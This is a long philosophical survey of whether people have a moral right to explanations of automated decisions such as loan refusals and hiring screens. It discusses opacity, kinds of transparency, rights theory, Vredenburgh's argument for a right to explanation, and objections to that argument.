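# The right to know how automated systems decide: transparency, trust, consent and contestation

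## What a right to know how a system decides would be

The right to know how automated systems decide is a moral right that some philosophers attribute to people when software makes, or helps to make, important decisions about them. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, gives recruitment, healthcare triage, content moderation and predictive policing as examples, and notes that some systems replace human judgement while others only support it. Many such decisions come from technology-mediated institutions, which are public or private organisations that deal with people largely through software, data and digital platforms. The person an institution decides about is called the decision subject. Philosophers disagree about whether decision subjects have this right and, if they do, what it entitles them to learn. Lawyers separately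 dispute whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains a legal version of it.

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan, and when she telephones, the clerk says he can see only that the system turned her down. Something similar happened in 2019 with the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple developed with Goldman Sachs. Kim and Routledge (2021) report in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* that Jamie Hansson's husband received a credit limit twenty times hers, although the couple filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm.

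The loan applicant might want to know whether a person looked at her application at all. She might want to see the information the bank held about her, to check it. She might ask which factors count in general and how much, which of them led to her refusal, or what she would have to change before applying again. She might ask why the bank thinks those factors justify refusing anyone. She might suspect that women, or people from her part of town, fare worse than others, and want figures to check this. Or she might care little about information and want someone with authority to review the decision.

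A bank could satisfy some of these requests without satisfying the others. A printout of the program, for instance, would not help her find out whether her file contains somebody else's debts. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) shows that the usual formulas do little to narrow down what she is owed. The GDPR refers to "meaningful information", and some writers say that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. But the fact that an opaque algorithm made the decision is meaningful information and, in a loose sense, answers the question of why she was refused, so by that standard the clerk has already explained the refusal.

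### Opacity and transparency

A decision process is opaque when the people it affects cannot understand it. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) traces opacity to three sources: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, people's lack of technical training, and the nature of machine learning, in which a computer derives a decision rule from data instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The bank may keep its scoring model secret to protect its intellectual property or, as *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) adds, to stop applicants from gaming it. Even if the bank published the code, most applicants could not read it. And when a model combines many interdependent values, an expert with full access may be able to compute the result but not to explain it as reasoning that a person could follow.

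These kinds of opacity need different remedies. A legal order can end secrecy, and free expert help can make up for a lack of training. Neither helps much with complexity, where the bank would have to build a simpler model or an understandable approximation of its current one. Opacity also occurs without computers. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2021), which defends a right of this kind, begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, whose protagonist goes through an entire criminal process without learning the charge or the rules.

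Writers do not always mean the same thing by "opacity". Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that opacity may be a property of a system or may depend on what the people facing it are in a position to know. In the second sense, the same scoring model can be clear to a bank's engineer and opaque to the bank's customers. Hayes and colleagues largely follow the philosopher Claus Beisbart, for whom opacity requires a barrier to knowledge, not just ignorance. On this view, a short, plainly worded lending rule is not opaque just because an applicant has not bothered to read it.

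They accordingly define transparency as a state of affairs in which relevant, understandable information about an object is available and accessible to an audience, and sufficient for that audience's purpose. The same documents may therefore make the bank transparent to a regulator checking for discrimination but not to the woman who wants to know about her loan. They also distinguish transparency from openness, which is an organisation's attitude. An open bank may publish a lot of useless information, and useful information about a secretive bank may come out against its will. Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, similarly worry that people too readily equate being able to see a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

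Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, examines what skilled people can fail to know about the systems they build and use, even when nothing is kept secret from them. The paper's cases come mostly from science, but the three kinds of transparency it distinguishes also apply to the bank. Functional transparency is knowledge of the general rule by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Machine learning involves two such rules, the procedure that learns from past data and the decision rule it produces, so a bank that names only its training method has not explained how it scores applicants. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out the rule. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data.

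Creel argues that each of these can exist without the others. Cosmologists had long relied on two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, to compute the same quantities. They knew what the programs were supposed to calculate but had an imperfect grasp of how the code did it, and they discovered coding errors only when they compared the two packages' results. By contrast, an observer can trace how every unit in a small neural network (a model made up of many simple connected units) responds to an input and still be unable to say what rule the network uses to classify things.

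Run transparency matters most when the problem is in the data. Creel's example is the risk scores that courts use in bond and sentencing decisions, which often count a defendant's earlier arrests. If police are more likely to arrest members of one race for the same conduct, using the count brings racial bias into the sentence. Nobody could discover this from the rule or the code without also knowing how the data were produced and how the software uses them. Similarly, the loan applicant's file might contain another person's missed payment, though the rule and the code may both be faultless. But even if experts had all three kinds of knowledge about the bank's system, the applicant would be no better off until somebody explained the relevant part in terms she could use.

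### Before or after, the system or the case

In the legal debate, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) classifies explanations differently, by timing and by content. An ex ante explanation comes before the decision and an ex post explanation after it. The content may concern the system's functionality, meaning its general logic, purpose and likely consequences, or the reasons and individual circumstances behind a specific decision.

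Their example is credit scoring. Before scoring an applicant, the provider can tell her what types of data the system uses, that its purpose is to assign a credit score, and that lenders may use the score to set her interest rate. Afterwards, the provider can repeat this and add her score, the data that went into it and the weight each item carried. This is much less than run transparency in Creel's sense, which extends to the hardware, but it is probably as much as a customer could want to know about the run.

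An explanation can come before or after a decision, and it can cover how the system works in general or the rationale for a particular decision. That rationale cannot be given before the decision is made, so Kim and Routledge count three kinds of explanation: general and in advance, general and afterwards, and specific and afterwards. They add that the two general explanations may differ, because the logic of a learning system can change during training or processing.

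Wachter and colleagues do allow for one complication. If a model is simple or linear and the provider discloses it in full, people can in principle predict the rationale of a decision before it happens. Suppose that the bank publishes the following rule, where *y* is the number of years an applicant has spent in her present job and *m* is the number of payments she missed in the past two years:

score = 60 + 5*y* − 20*m*

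The bank lends to anyone who scores 70 or more. An applicant with four years in her job and one missed payment scores 60 + 20 − 20 = 60, so she can work out in advance that the bank will refuse her, and why. But she can predict only the decision that the rule requires. She cannot foresee that a clerk will type a 2 where there should be a 1, or that a credit agency will attach a stranger's missed payment to her file. Even for a rule this simple, full disclosure in advance does not make a later explanation of the case redundant. For a model with thousands of interacting values, applicants cannot in practice predict even the decision that the rule requires.

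### Causes, motives and justifications

"Why did you refuse me?" is also ambiguous about the kind of explanation wanted. Vredenburgh distinguishes causal, intentional and normative explanations. A causal explanation states what brought something about. In Vredenburgh's example, Aruna fails to collect a friend from the airport because Aruna is ill. The illness is a cause, but not a reason on which Aruna acted. An intentional explanation gives an agent's motivating reasons. For example, a loan officer turns an applicant down because he takes her missed payment as a sign of unreliability. A normative explanation gives the considerations that count in favour of an act or a rule. In the loan case, these might be that people with a recent missed payment are less likely to repay, and that a lender has good reason not to make loans that will fail.

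If an officer refuses an applicant out of prejudice when the bank had good reason to refuse, the intentional explanation differs from the normative one. Where software applies the rule, there may be no officer whose motives could explain the refusal, and the nearest substitute is the motives of the managers who adopted it. A causal account can be correct in every detail without showing that the refusal was justified. For example, the fact that a missed payment took twenty points off a score does not show that it should have. The term "causal explanation" is also ambiguous, because it may refer to the causes of the refusal or to the causes of the outcome the bank cares about, such as repayment. Vredenburgh mostly has the latter in mind.

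Taylor uses a looser notion, on which we can at least partly explain an event by identifying a difference maker, a factor without which the event would not have occurred. Under the bank's published rule, the missed payment is a difference maker, because without it the applicant would have scored 80. Her short employment is another, because with six years in the job she would have scored 70. Computer scientists call such statements counterfactual explanations. Both are true, and the bank has to choose which to give her. For Taylor, the choice depends on context. Engineers who ask about a stolen car may want to know how the glass broke, while a friend of the thief wants to know why he stole it.

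### Claims, liberties and promises

A right is more than something that would be good to have. According to Taylor, access to explanations may be valuable, but people have a right to it only if its value is great enough to justify the burden on whoever must provide the explanations.

Much of the vocabulary for stating such a right comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), a person A has a liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege, to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it. Anyone walking along a beach, for example, has a liberty to pick up a shell. A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee, for instance, has a claim to her wages. The loan applicant has a liberty to ask the bank for its reasons, but this doesn't oblige the bank to answer.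 Vredenburgh argues for a claim right because a mere liberty would leave access to explanations at the decision-makers' discretion. It would also be a positive right, because it would require the bank to supply something and not merely to leave the applicant alone.

Whether she could have such a claim depends partly on what rights are for. On the choice theory, or will theory, a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in an earlier version of the Encyclopedia entry, called the holder "a small scale sovereign". On the interest theory, rights protect the holder's well-being, and control over other people's duties is only one thing that may serve it. Frydrych (2019), in *What Is the Will Theory of Rights?*, notes that the debate tends to concern rights that correlate with duties, as the right at issue here does.

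Elia (2009), in *Transparency rights, technology, and trust*, applies a version of this dispute to corporate information. The theorists whom Elia calls classical hold that rights protect freedom of choice and action, and that people's only default duty to one another is not to interfere with that freedom. By this reasoning, a bank that keeps its scoring method secret does not stop an applicant from doing anything she was free to do before, whereas a duty to disclose would restrict what the bank may do with its own information. The bank therefore has such a duty only if it chooses to take one on, for example by promising customers a reason for every refusal or writing that promise into the contract. Elia calls the claims that customers gain this way special rights, and cites the voluntary commitments that multinational companies make under the United Nations Global Compact.

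That conclusion needs more than the choice theory's account of what a right is. If a parliament imposed a duty of disclosure on banks and let each applicant enforce or waive it, she would have the kind of control over another's duty that Hart described. The conclusion also depends on the premise that people owe each other only non-interference until they agree to more, which rules out a moral right without a promise. One may also doubt that ignorance leaves choice intact, since someone who does not know the rules can hardly choose how to act under them.

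For interest theorists, a right to disclosure does not depend on a promise. Elia, who sides with them, counts health, safety and just treatment among the interests that rights protect, and holds that a company may have a duty to disclose regardless of its own attitude to disclosure. Vredenburgh makes a similar argument from an interest in informed self-advocacy, which is roughly the ability to represent oneself to decision-makers, plan around their rules and hold them to account. Almost any fact about a bank might serve someone's interests, so interest theorists have to say which interests are weighty enough to create a duty and how much disclosure they justify.

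### Trust, consent, contestation and recourse

Trust is an attitude. Someone who trusts a bank accepts being vulnerable to what it does. The bank is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. Trust and trustworthiness can vary independently, and an explanation that increases an applicant's trust in a careless lender does not help her.

Consent changes what one party may do to another. Kim and Routledge describe it as a relation with four terms, in which A consents to B's doing something to A under a certain explanation, and so permits B to do it in line with that explanation. On the traditional view they describe, the consent counts only if A gave it voluntarily, was reasonably competent to choose and was reasonably well informed.

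Contestation means challenging a decision as mistaken, unfair or unauthorised. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances so that the same system gives a better result next time. The applicant can contest the refusal if the missed payment on her file was never hers. If it was, she can stay in her job for two more years and apply again. Advice about recourse takes the rule and the record as given, so it is little help to someone the bank has wrongly refused.

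### Which premises need which evidence

An argument for the right usually rests on several kinds of premises, some of them moral. It may assume, for example, that a person's interest in understanding why they were refused a loan is strong enough to place a duty on the lender, that consent to unforeseeable uses of data is defective, or that a private bank owes its customers what a public authority owes citizens. Surveys can show how many people accept these claims, but not whether the claims are right.

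Formal analysis, by contrast, can address whether an explanation contains enough information to expose a mistake. One can write down a rule like the bank's, state exactly what the applicant learns from the explanation, and work out which errors she could detect. Taylor's scepticism about the right also rests partly on a technical claim, that the explanations people have reason to want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems.

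Other premises are about how people behave. Kim and Routledge argue that a firm's willingness to explain itself afterwards assures users that they can trust it in a way nothing else does. Experiments are needed to find out how far explanations lead people to trust the firms that deserve it, or to appeal when they have grounds. Vredenburgh holds that the burden of providing explanations is tolerable, and cites existing legal duties to give reasons as evidence. Only the records of courts, regulators and the institutions themselves can show how heavy a burden those duties have been and whether they have helped anyone overturn a wrong decision.

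## The argument from people's basic interests

Elia argues that companies have a moral duty to give their stakeholders the information they need to protect their basic interests, such as health, safety, just treatment, privacy and autonomy. Stakeholders include employees, customers, investors and the communities where the companies operate. Someone who lives beside a factory, for example, cannot protect herself from a health risk that only the factory's owners know about.

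This right to know is instrumental, meaning that people have it because of what the information allows them to do. For Elia, a company's pollution figures matter because people can use them to protect themselves, and one can weigh that benefit against the burdens of disclosure. If knowledge were valued for its own sake, it would be hard to explain why the company should publish those figures but not the minutes of every meeting.

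Some writers on information ethics likewise deny that transparency is an ethical principle in itself. They treat it as a condition that can enable or impair other ethical practices. If a bank publishes how it scores loan applicants, it may help them detect discrimination, but publishing their files would violate their privacy. Elia could accept this view, because an instrumental right requires only that transparency's enabling role is sometimes important enough to put a company under a duty.

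### What should guide disclosure

When Elia wrote, in 2009, many management writers expected companies to become open without any such duty, because new technology had made information easy to share and they thought customers and investors would prefer open companies. Elia replies that technology makes disclosure possible but cannot determine what a company should disclose. Companies adopt the systems that keep them competitive, and those systems rarely show outsiders anything the company has not vetted. Corporate websites, for instance, tend to be superficial and seldom criticize the company. The most vulnerable people are also often the least likely to get information that bears on their interests. Partial disclosure may even do more harm than none if it convinces people that they have seen what matters or, as some research on conflicts of interest suggests, makes the discloser feel free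 to act selfishly.

Elia does not think a general duty of openness can be based on the market either. A bank that has lost its customers' confidence may have to be open to survive, but a drug company may lose earnings by releasing data from its clinical trials. The argument that all companies owe openness to the market, because markets work best when everyone has perfect information, depends on a moral judgement about whose interests matter. The factory's neighbour may never buy anything from it, so the risk to her health counts as relevant information only if one has already decided that a company must consider the harm it does to outsiders.

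Elia's own rule is that companies must keep disclosing information until further disclosure would no longer advance stakeholders' interests, or would violate equally significant interests of the company or of other people. A company may normally keep its employees' blogs on an internal network, for example, because outsiders seldom need them to protect themselves and the company has an interest in staying competitive. A blog about next year's health insurance may matter a good deal to staff, but the company's latest environmental audit matters more to outsiders. There is a strong presumption in favour of disclosing accurate financial accounts both inside and outside the company, though the details of a particular business could override it.

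The duty can extend to information that nobody has yet produced. During the financial crisis, firms held mortgage-based securities that they could not value. Elia argues that if better accounting or computer modelling would have made this possible, the industry violated its stakeholders' right to know, because it had the power to create the data. By the same reasoning, a lender could not excuse itself by saying that it had never checked how its scoring model treats women, if it could have checked at a reasonable cost.

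It is less clear how much the right protects a single person. Elia describes the weighing as consequentialist, and if that means adding up gains and losses, small savings for many people could outweigh a serious loss to a few. A bank with five million customers might save each of them a few pence by never explaining a refusal, and the total might exceed the losses of the several hundred people it refused by mistake. Elia's condition that the competing interests be "equally significant" might exclude this result, but applying it would then require a way to compare interests that does not just add them up.

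### Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation

*The Right to Explanation* makes the comparison using an account of rights that Vredenburgh takes from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. For Scanlon, rights are constraints on the discretion of people or institutions, and they are justified as a necessary and feasible way to prevent the unacceptable results of unlimited discretion. A proposed right must meet three conditions. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, it must protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and the burden it imposes must be tolerable. Vredenburgh counts the burden as tolerable if the requirement can be justified to each person, so that nobody could reasonably reject it. This involves comparing the complaints that individuals would have without the right with those they would have with it. Different people's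 complaints are not added together, so if five million people each lose a few pence, their very small complaints do not amount to a large one.

Vredenburgh's argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. People have a weighty and widespread interest in informed self-advocacy within hierarchical institutions that they cannot reasonably avoid.
2. The opacity of those institutions threatens this interest.
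3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
4. A requirement to provide explanations has a tolerable cost for everyone.
5. People therefore have a claim right to explanations against the decision-makers in such institutions.

Informed self-advocacy consists of three abilities. Representation is the ability to have one's interests and values taken into account when somebody makes the rules. Agency is the ability to plan one's conduct around existing rules, for instance by getting the qualifications a job requires. Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfair treatment corrected.

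Vredenburgh gives the example of teachers in Washington, D.C., who lacked these abilities. In 2009 the city introduced IMPACT, a teacher evaluation system that relied on a complex, proprietary model from Mathematica Policy Research, and used the results to help decide whom to dismiss. Teachers could not find anyone to explain why the city had fired their colleagues. Without an explanation, a teacher cannot argue about what the model ought to measure, adapt her teaching to meet its standard, or show that its assessment of her is wrong.

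The abilities support each other. Spending three years on a qualification makes little sense unless one is fairly confident that an employer or official who overlooks it will correct the mistake. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* similarly argues that using opaque algorithms in life-changing decisions can prevent people from shaping their lives according to their own goals and preferences.

Vredenburgh restricts the argument to institutions that are both hierarchical and non-voluntary, because most people do without explanations of many things that affect them. A chess club, for example, might pick its team by a secret formula, but a disappointed member could leave. In a hierarchy, some people have the authority to set goals, give orders and distribute benefits and burdens, and they may do so for bad reasons. Managers also do not fully understand the interests of the people below them,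 who in turn do not know all the rules. An institution is non-voluntary if it unavoidably exercises coercive or manipulative power, or if it distributes goods that matter so much to justice that people cannot reasonably do without them. The state meets the first condition, and some private firms meet the second.

Vredenburgh argues that legitimacy and fairness in such institutions require informed self-advocacy. Punishment is legitimate only if people had the chance to avoid it by obeying the rules. Competition for scarce goods is fair only if the competitors are about equally able to find out what the rules reward. People have an interest in staying alive in any society, but their interest in informed self-advocacy arises because modern societies give so much power to large organisations that run on rules.

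Dealing with a particular bank may be voluntary, since an applicant can go to another, but she cannot reasonably avoid the credit market as a whole. Someone might conclude that regulators owe her an account of how lending works but that no individual bank owes her an explanation. This reply is weaker if the banks all rely on the same few scoring companies, because an error in one company's file will then affect her applications at several banks.

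The second premise is less controversial. Critics of bureaucracy were complaining about its opacity a century ago. Vredenburgh argues that the same power and complexity that make self-advocacy important also make it difficult. Software adds new ways to exercise power without explanation. For example, a platform can automatically remove a worker whose customer ratings fall below a certain level.

### What the explanations have to contain

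To support the third premise, Vredenburgh identifies the information each ability requires. All three require knowledge of the relevant rules, since people cannot criticise, follow or enforce a rule they do not know. Representation and accountability also require a normative explanation of the rule or of how a decision-maker applied it.

Vredenburgh illustrates this with how American government agencies make rules. An agency must publish a notice of the proposed rule and invite public comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all traffic equally. Suppose it had asked only whether providers should treat all transmissions equally, and had given no reasons on either side. Most people would not have known which considerations mattered, so their answers might not have reflected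 their interests or values. An explanation of the rule's purpose gives people something to agree or disagree with. It only has to state the rule and the main reasons for it, and does not have to convince every reasonable citizen, as some political philosophers require of a public justification.

Agency requires causal explanations of what people in general have to do to bring about the outcome that the rule is meant to reward, such as repaying a loan. Vredenburgh's proposal therefore differs from the counterfactual explanations that computer scientists usually offer, which concern a single decision.

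A person needs to know both the causes and the rule. Suppose that a steady job and some savings each make people more likely to repay their loans. An applicant who knows this might start saving. But the bank in the last section's example adds five points for each year in the present job and subtracts twenty for each recent missed payment, so savings would not raise her score. Vredenburgh makes a similar point about credit scores, which may favour one financial ratio over another.

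Conversely, if people know only the rule, they may learn to satisfy it without achieving its purpose. Vredenburgh's example is a university that builds sports facilities because a ranking rewards them, although its students are no better off. Vredenburgh hopes that causal explanations will discourage this by directing people towards what produces the outcome. They can do so only if the rule rewards real causes. A model built purely to predict repayment may give points for characteristics that correlate with repayment but do not cause it. An applicant would then have a better chance of getting the loan by imitating those characteristics than by becoming a more reliable borrower.

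### Whether evidence would do instead

The third premise also requires explanations to be better than the alternatives. One alternative, which may be cheaper, is to give people evidence that something has gone wrong. For example, an auditor could test whether a hiring system disadvantages disabled people and publish the result without explaining how the system works or why the employer uses it.

Vredenburgh considers the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Behm was qualified, but every employer turned him down. All of the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, but no employer had complained about his behaviour since then. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity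 Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, alleging that the companies' use of the tests was discriminatory. The companies had not explained their decisions, but the friend's information was enough to start the complaint.

Vredenburgh answers that most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father. They might learn that they had scored "red" without realising that anything was objectionable about it. Some employers similarly use credit scores to judge whether applicants are trustworthy. An applicant may discover that she was rejected because of her credit score, but she needs to know the employer's reasoning to see that it relies on doubtful evidence of trustworthiness and to challenge the decision.

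This is fair for the applicant with a poor credit score, but the comparison with Behm is imperfect because he had expert help and no explanation, while the other applicants Vredenburgh imagines have neither. An applicant with an explanation but no expert help might read that the test identifies people who stay calm with difficult customers, and find that reasonable. Behm's case seems to show at least as much about the value of a lawyer as about the value of an explanation.

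A better comparison would be between two applicants who both have evidence and a free lawyer, only one of whom also has the employer's reasons. She is still better off, because her lawyer knows what the employer believes the test measures and can investigate whether it does. This does not show that the employer must give everyone these reasons at the start. American discrimination law often requires an employer to explain itself only after there is evidence of unfairness. The commission treats it as a warning sign if an employer hires members of one group at less than about 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. If a shop hires 30 of every 100 men who apply and 18 of every 100 women, the women's rate is only 60 per cent of the men's, and the shop has to justify its procedure. Vredenburgh approves of this arrangement.

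But the trigger might never apply to someone like Behm. Employers usually do not know which applicants have bipolar disorder, so nobody can calculate how often they hire such applicants. This is some reason to make employers say in advance what a test is for and why they think it is relevant. Vredenburgh draws only this conclusion from the case, and leaves open whether employers owe explanations for all or even most of their hiring decisions.

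### The cost of explaining

The fourth premise faces a dilemma. An explanation is useful only if it is true and the applicant can understand it. A simple explanation of a complicated system may leave out what she needs, while a detailed one may be too difficult for anyone but an expert. The institution could avoid this by working out what each person needs to know and explaining it in terms suited to her. But then it would have to collect more information about people, record the details of every decision and pay staff to write the explanations. So explanations seem either not to help the people who receive them or to cost too much for the institutions that provide them.

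Vredenburgh replies that institutions owe people only a high-level description of the relevant rules. For software, this means what Creel calls functional transparency, not structural or run transparency, which would be harder to provide. If the real model is too complex to describe, engineers can build a simpler model with explicit rules and test whether it gives the same outputs for new cases. The bank can then use the simpler model to explain decisions made by the complex one. Human organisations already do something similar, since staff handbooks state rules that officials follow only roughly. British guidance on workplace discipline, for example, tells employers to have clear rules and to record the reasons for any action they take.

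Existing practices like these show that institutions can manage the work of giving reasons when people make the decisions and follow rules that they can state. They are weaker evidence about models that nobody can summarise accurately. Explanations of such models may well take little work to produce. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) notes that software can generate in seconds explanations that would take a hiring manager hours, which matters when a vacancy attracts hundreds of applicants. In the paper's survey, 44 per cent of respondents were unwilling to pay for an explanation. But they also wanted explanations strongly and thought that employers had an obligation to give them, and the idea of charging for one disgusted people, so their refusal to pay is poor evidence that they would not value an explanation.

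Inexpensive explanations are harder to make accurate. Suppose a bank has 20,000 applicants a year and explains its complex model's decisions with a simple model that agrees with it in 95 per cent of cases. For the other 1,000 applicants, the simple model predicts the opposite of what the bank decided. They may include many people with unusual circumstances, who are also the most likely to need an explanation. Even when the two models produce the same result, they may do so for different reasons. The bank might tell an applicant that it refused her because of a missed payment when the complex model refused her because of her postcode, and she would then have no reason to suspect discrimination.

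Vredenburgh recognises that a simplified model may give people only the illusion of understanding. But knowing the high-level rules can still help people find some mistakes. When the general method is wrong, as it was in the Australian welfare debt scheme, a person may be able to see that it does not fit her circumstances without learning how officials handled her case. The rules are much less useful when the method is sound but somebody has entered the wrong data.

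Finding out what causes what also costs money. Vredenburgh accepts that causal explanations require social science. A bank whose model only predicts who will repay may not know why they do, and learning this could require research that the bank would otherwise have no reason to pay for. A regulator or a university could do this research once for all lenders, which would be cheaper but would move part of the duty away from the bank.

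### Free experts

Vredenburgh's other reply to the dilemma is that people should not have to understand the rules without help. It would be unreasonable to expect them to master every institution that affects them when they have lives to lead. Vredenburgh therefore includes access to free experts and advocates in the right to explanation.

Claimants in Indiana lost such help when the state tried to automate decisions about welfare eligibility. According to Vi Simpson, a state senator, they used to be able to phone their caseworker to find out which document was missing or where they had forgotten to sign. After automation, they received notices saying they had failed to cooperate, and they had nobody to call. A caseworker could have told them what the notice meant and whether to correct the form or contest the decision.

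Expertise is also unequally distributed. Lawyers learn at work how to deal with legal rules and can use this knowledge in their own lives, while plumbers gain no comparable advantage from their work. An expert who helps many people can also notice patterns that none of them could see alone. If a hundred applicants with the same diagnosis told one advocate that employers kept rejecting them after a personality test, she could see a pattern that Behm could only suspect. Experts in this role reduce the need for a detailed account of each decision, which lowers the institution's costs.

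An advocate who has found a pattern in an institution's decisions still needs an explanation of the institution's rules and how it defends them before she can argue that the pattern is unjustified. Vredenburgh also says little about whether the experts who explain decisions are independent. Caseworkers usually work for the agency whose decisions they explain, and some may hesitate to tell a claimant that the agency is wrong.

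Vredenburgh suggests that where the stakes of each decision are lower, the free experts could be AI systems that answer people's questions, with human experts kept for appeals and similar procedures. But a correct answer can still mislead. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which evaluates how language models explain denied requests, warns that an applicant who has three disqualifying problems but learns of only one may fix it, apply again and be refused again.

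This could happen even with the bank's simple rule, under which applicants start with 60 points and need 70. A woman who has just started a new job and missed two payments a little over a year ago would score 60 + 0 − 40 = 20. If an adviser mentions only the missed payments, she may wait a year until both have dropped off her record. Her score will then be 60 + 5 − 0 = 65, and the bank will refuse her again because she has not been in her job long enough.

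*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions include every reason or at least indicate that there are several. It notes that full disclosure is risky in computer security, where listing every reason for denying access could help an attacker probe the system. For benefits applicants, the harm from an incomplete explanation matters more than this risk.

### Different duties for different decisions

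Vredenburgh accepts that some useful systems will remain too complex to summarize accurately, and does not want to ban all of them, because an accurate model may help to distribute benefits and burdens fairly. How much explanation an institution owes therefore depends on what it is deciding.

If the stakes are low, the right does not apply. If they are high and the institution distributes harms or entitlements, the right forbids procedures so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply with the rules. Criminal punishment is the clearest example. The case for human experts is also strongest for criminal punishment and welfare claims. If the stakes are high but the institution distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough. Equality of opportunity requires that no candidates understand the criteria much better than others, not that every candidate understand them completely.

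The need for an explanation also depends on social conditions. In a country with large differences in income, poorer people may depend on credit to get an education, so correcting a mistaken refusal is more urgent, which may justify a more personal explanation. But if the government makes banks use several different scoring models, understanding any one of them becomes less important.

Decisions are sometimes hard to categorize. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement when explaining why American law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for every adverse decision. Vredenburgh treats a job with a particular employer as a benefit, since one rejection usually matters less than a refusal of credit. But if most employers in a town buy the same personality test, a single low score can shut someone out of nearly all available work. Vredenburgh's reasoning about multiple credit scores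 implies that these employers would owe more explanation than if each used a different method.

An explanation may also be the wrong remedy. Somebody who learns why an agency stopped her benefits can do little with the information unless she can appeal. And Vredenburgh thinks that where there are very few routes to a good job or a university place, it may be better to create more of them than to give people ever more detailed advice about how to compete.

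### When the criteria are not known in advance

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz accept that people have an interest in informed self-advocacy but deny that this interest can by itself justify a general right to explanation. They argue that an explanation serves this interest only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (someone can check it independently). They also argue that these two requirements conflict with the accuracy of decisions in "open-ended decision environments", where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go.

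A hiring decision can illustrate the conflict. Suppose a publisher needs an editor for a new series of books. It announces that it will score candidates out of ten on each of experience, references and a test in which they edit a chapter. Owen scores 8, 8 and 8, for a total of 24, and Leila scores 6, 7 and 8, for a total of 21. In the interview, Leila points out that the intended readers can already get most of the material free elsewhere, and she proposes a better series. The panel had not thought to look for this ability, but it now believes the ability matters more than anything on its list. It appoints Leila, and Owen asks why.

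The publisher could show Owen the scores. He could check them, but they are not why he lost, and they suggest that he should have won. Or it could tell him that Leila's judgement about the series impressed the panel. This may be true, but Owen cannot check it, and the panel might have said the same if it had simply liked her better. Notes of the interview would help establish what she said, but they would not show that it was a good enough reason to prefer her. The publisher could have made its explanation true and checkable by binding itself to the scores from the beginning. But then it would have appointed Owen, whom the panel now considers the weaker editor.

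Cordasco and Véliz argue that the trade-off arises when people make decisions and that a structurally similar one arises in AI systems. For instance, a hiring model trained on the careers of past editors might find useful patterns that nobody had thought to specify. Limiting the model to a few factors that candidates could check would discard some of what it had learned. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that requiring what they call thick explanation would systematically make decisions worse.

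How serious this is depends on whether open-ended judgement produces better decisions. The panel in the example noticed something important, but another panel might have been charmed by a candidate who only spoke well, and then invented a criterion to justify choosing them. A published list of criteria protects candidates against that. If a panel using its discretion decides no better than it would with the list, the publisher loses no accuracy by giving Owen an explanation he can check.

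Scanlon's test can justify limiting discretion even where discretion improves decisions. Criminal courts may not punish people for acts that were legal at the time, however dangerous the judge believes them to be, and few people think the rule's drawbacks are too great. In hiring, the complaints on the two sides are more evenly matched. If the publisher binds itself to the scores, Leila loses a job she would have done better than Owen, but if it doesn't, Owen has no way to tell whether the panel treated him fairly. A general right would require Owen's complaint always to be the stronger, and it isn't clear that it is.

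The objection does not apply where somebody has already fixed the criteria. A welfare agency, for example, has to apply the eligibility rules that the legislature gave it, even if officials think they could choose better ones. An accurate decision in that setting is one that follows the rules, so a claimant can use a true and checkable account of them to show that the agency got her case wrong. The bank's published scoring rule is an intermediate case. The bank can explain exactly how it applied the rule, but if it could predict repayment better by constantly revising the rule, it loses accuracy by keeping it simple and stable.

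Vredenburgh could also reply that institutions owe people the high-level rules and the main reasons for them, and that for competitive benefits these can be quite abstract. The publisher could tell all the candidates that it might revise its criteria during the interviews, and tell Owen afterwards which consideration was decisive. He could then object if the consideration were irrelevant or discriminatory, but he could not verify that the panel was telling the truth. A free advocate could partly make up for this at a large employer by comparing many decisions, but a publisher that appoints one editor every few years makes too few decisions to compare.

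None of this justifies a stricter standard for software than for people. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* reviews evidence that human decisions often have serious transparency problems too, and warns against holding automated systems to an unrealistically high standard. Vredenburgh thinks requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for human decision-makers, and perhaps stricter, because explanations of algorithms are easy to produce. That reason is persuasive only for systems whose explanations are also accurate.

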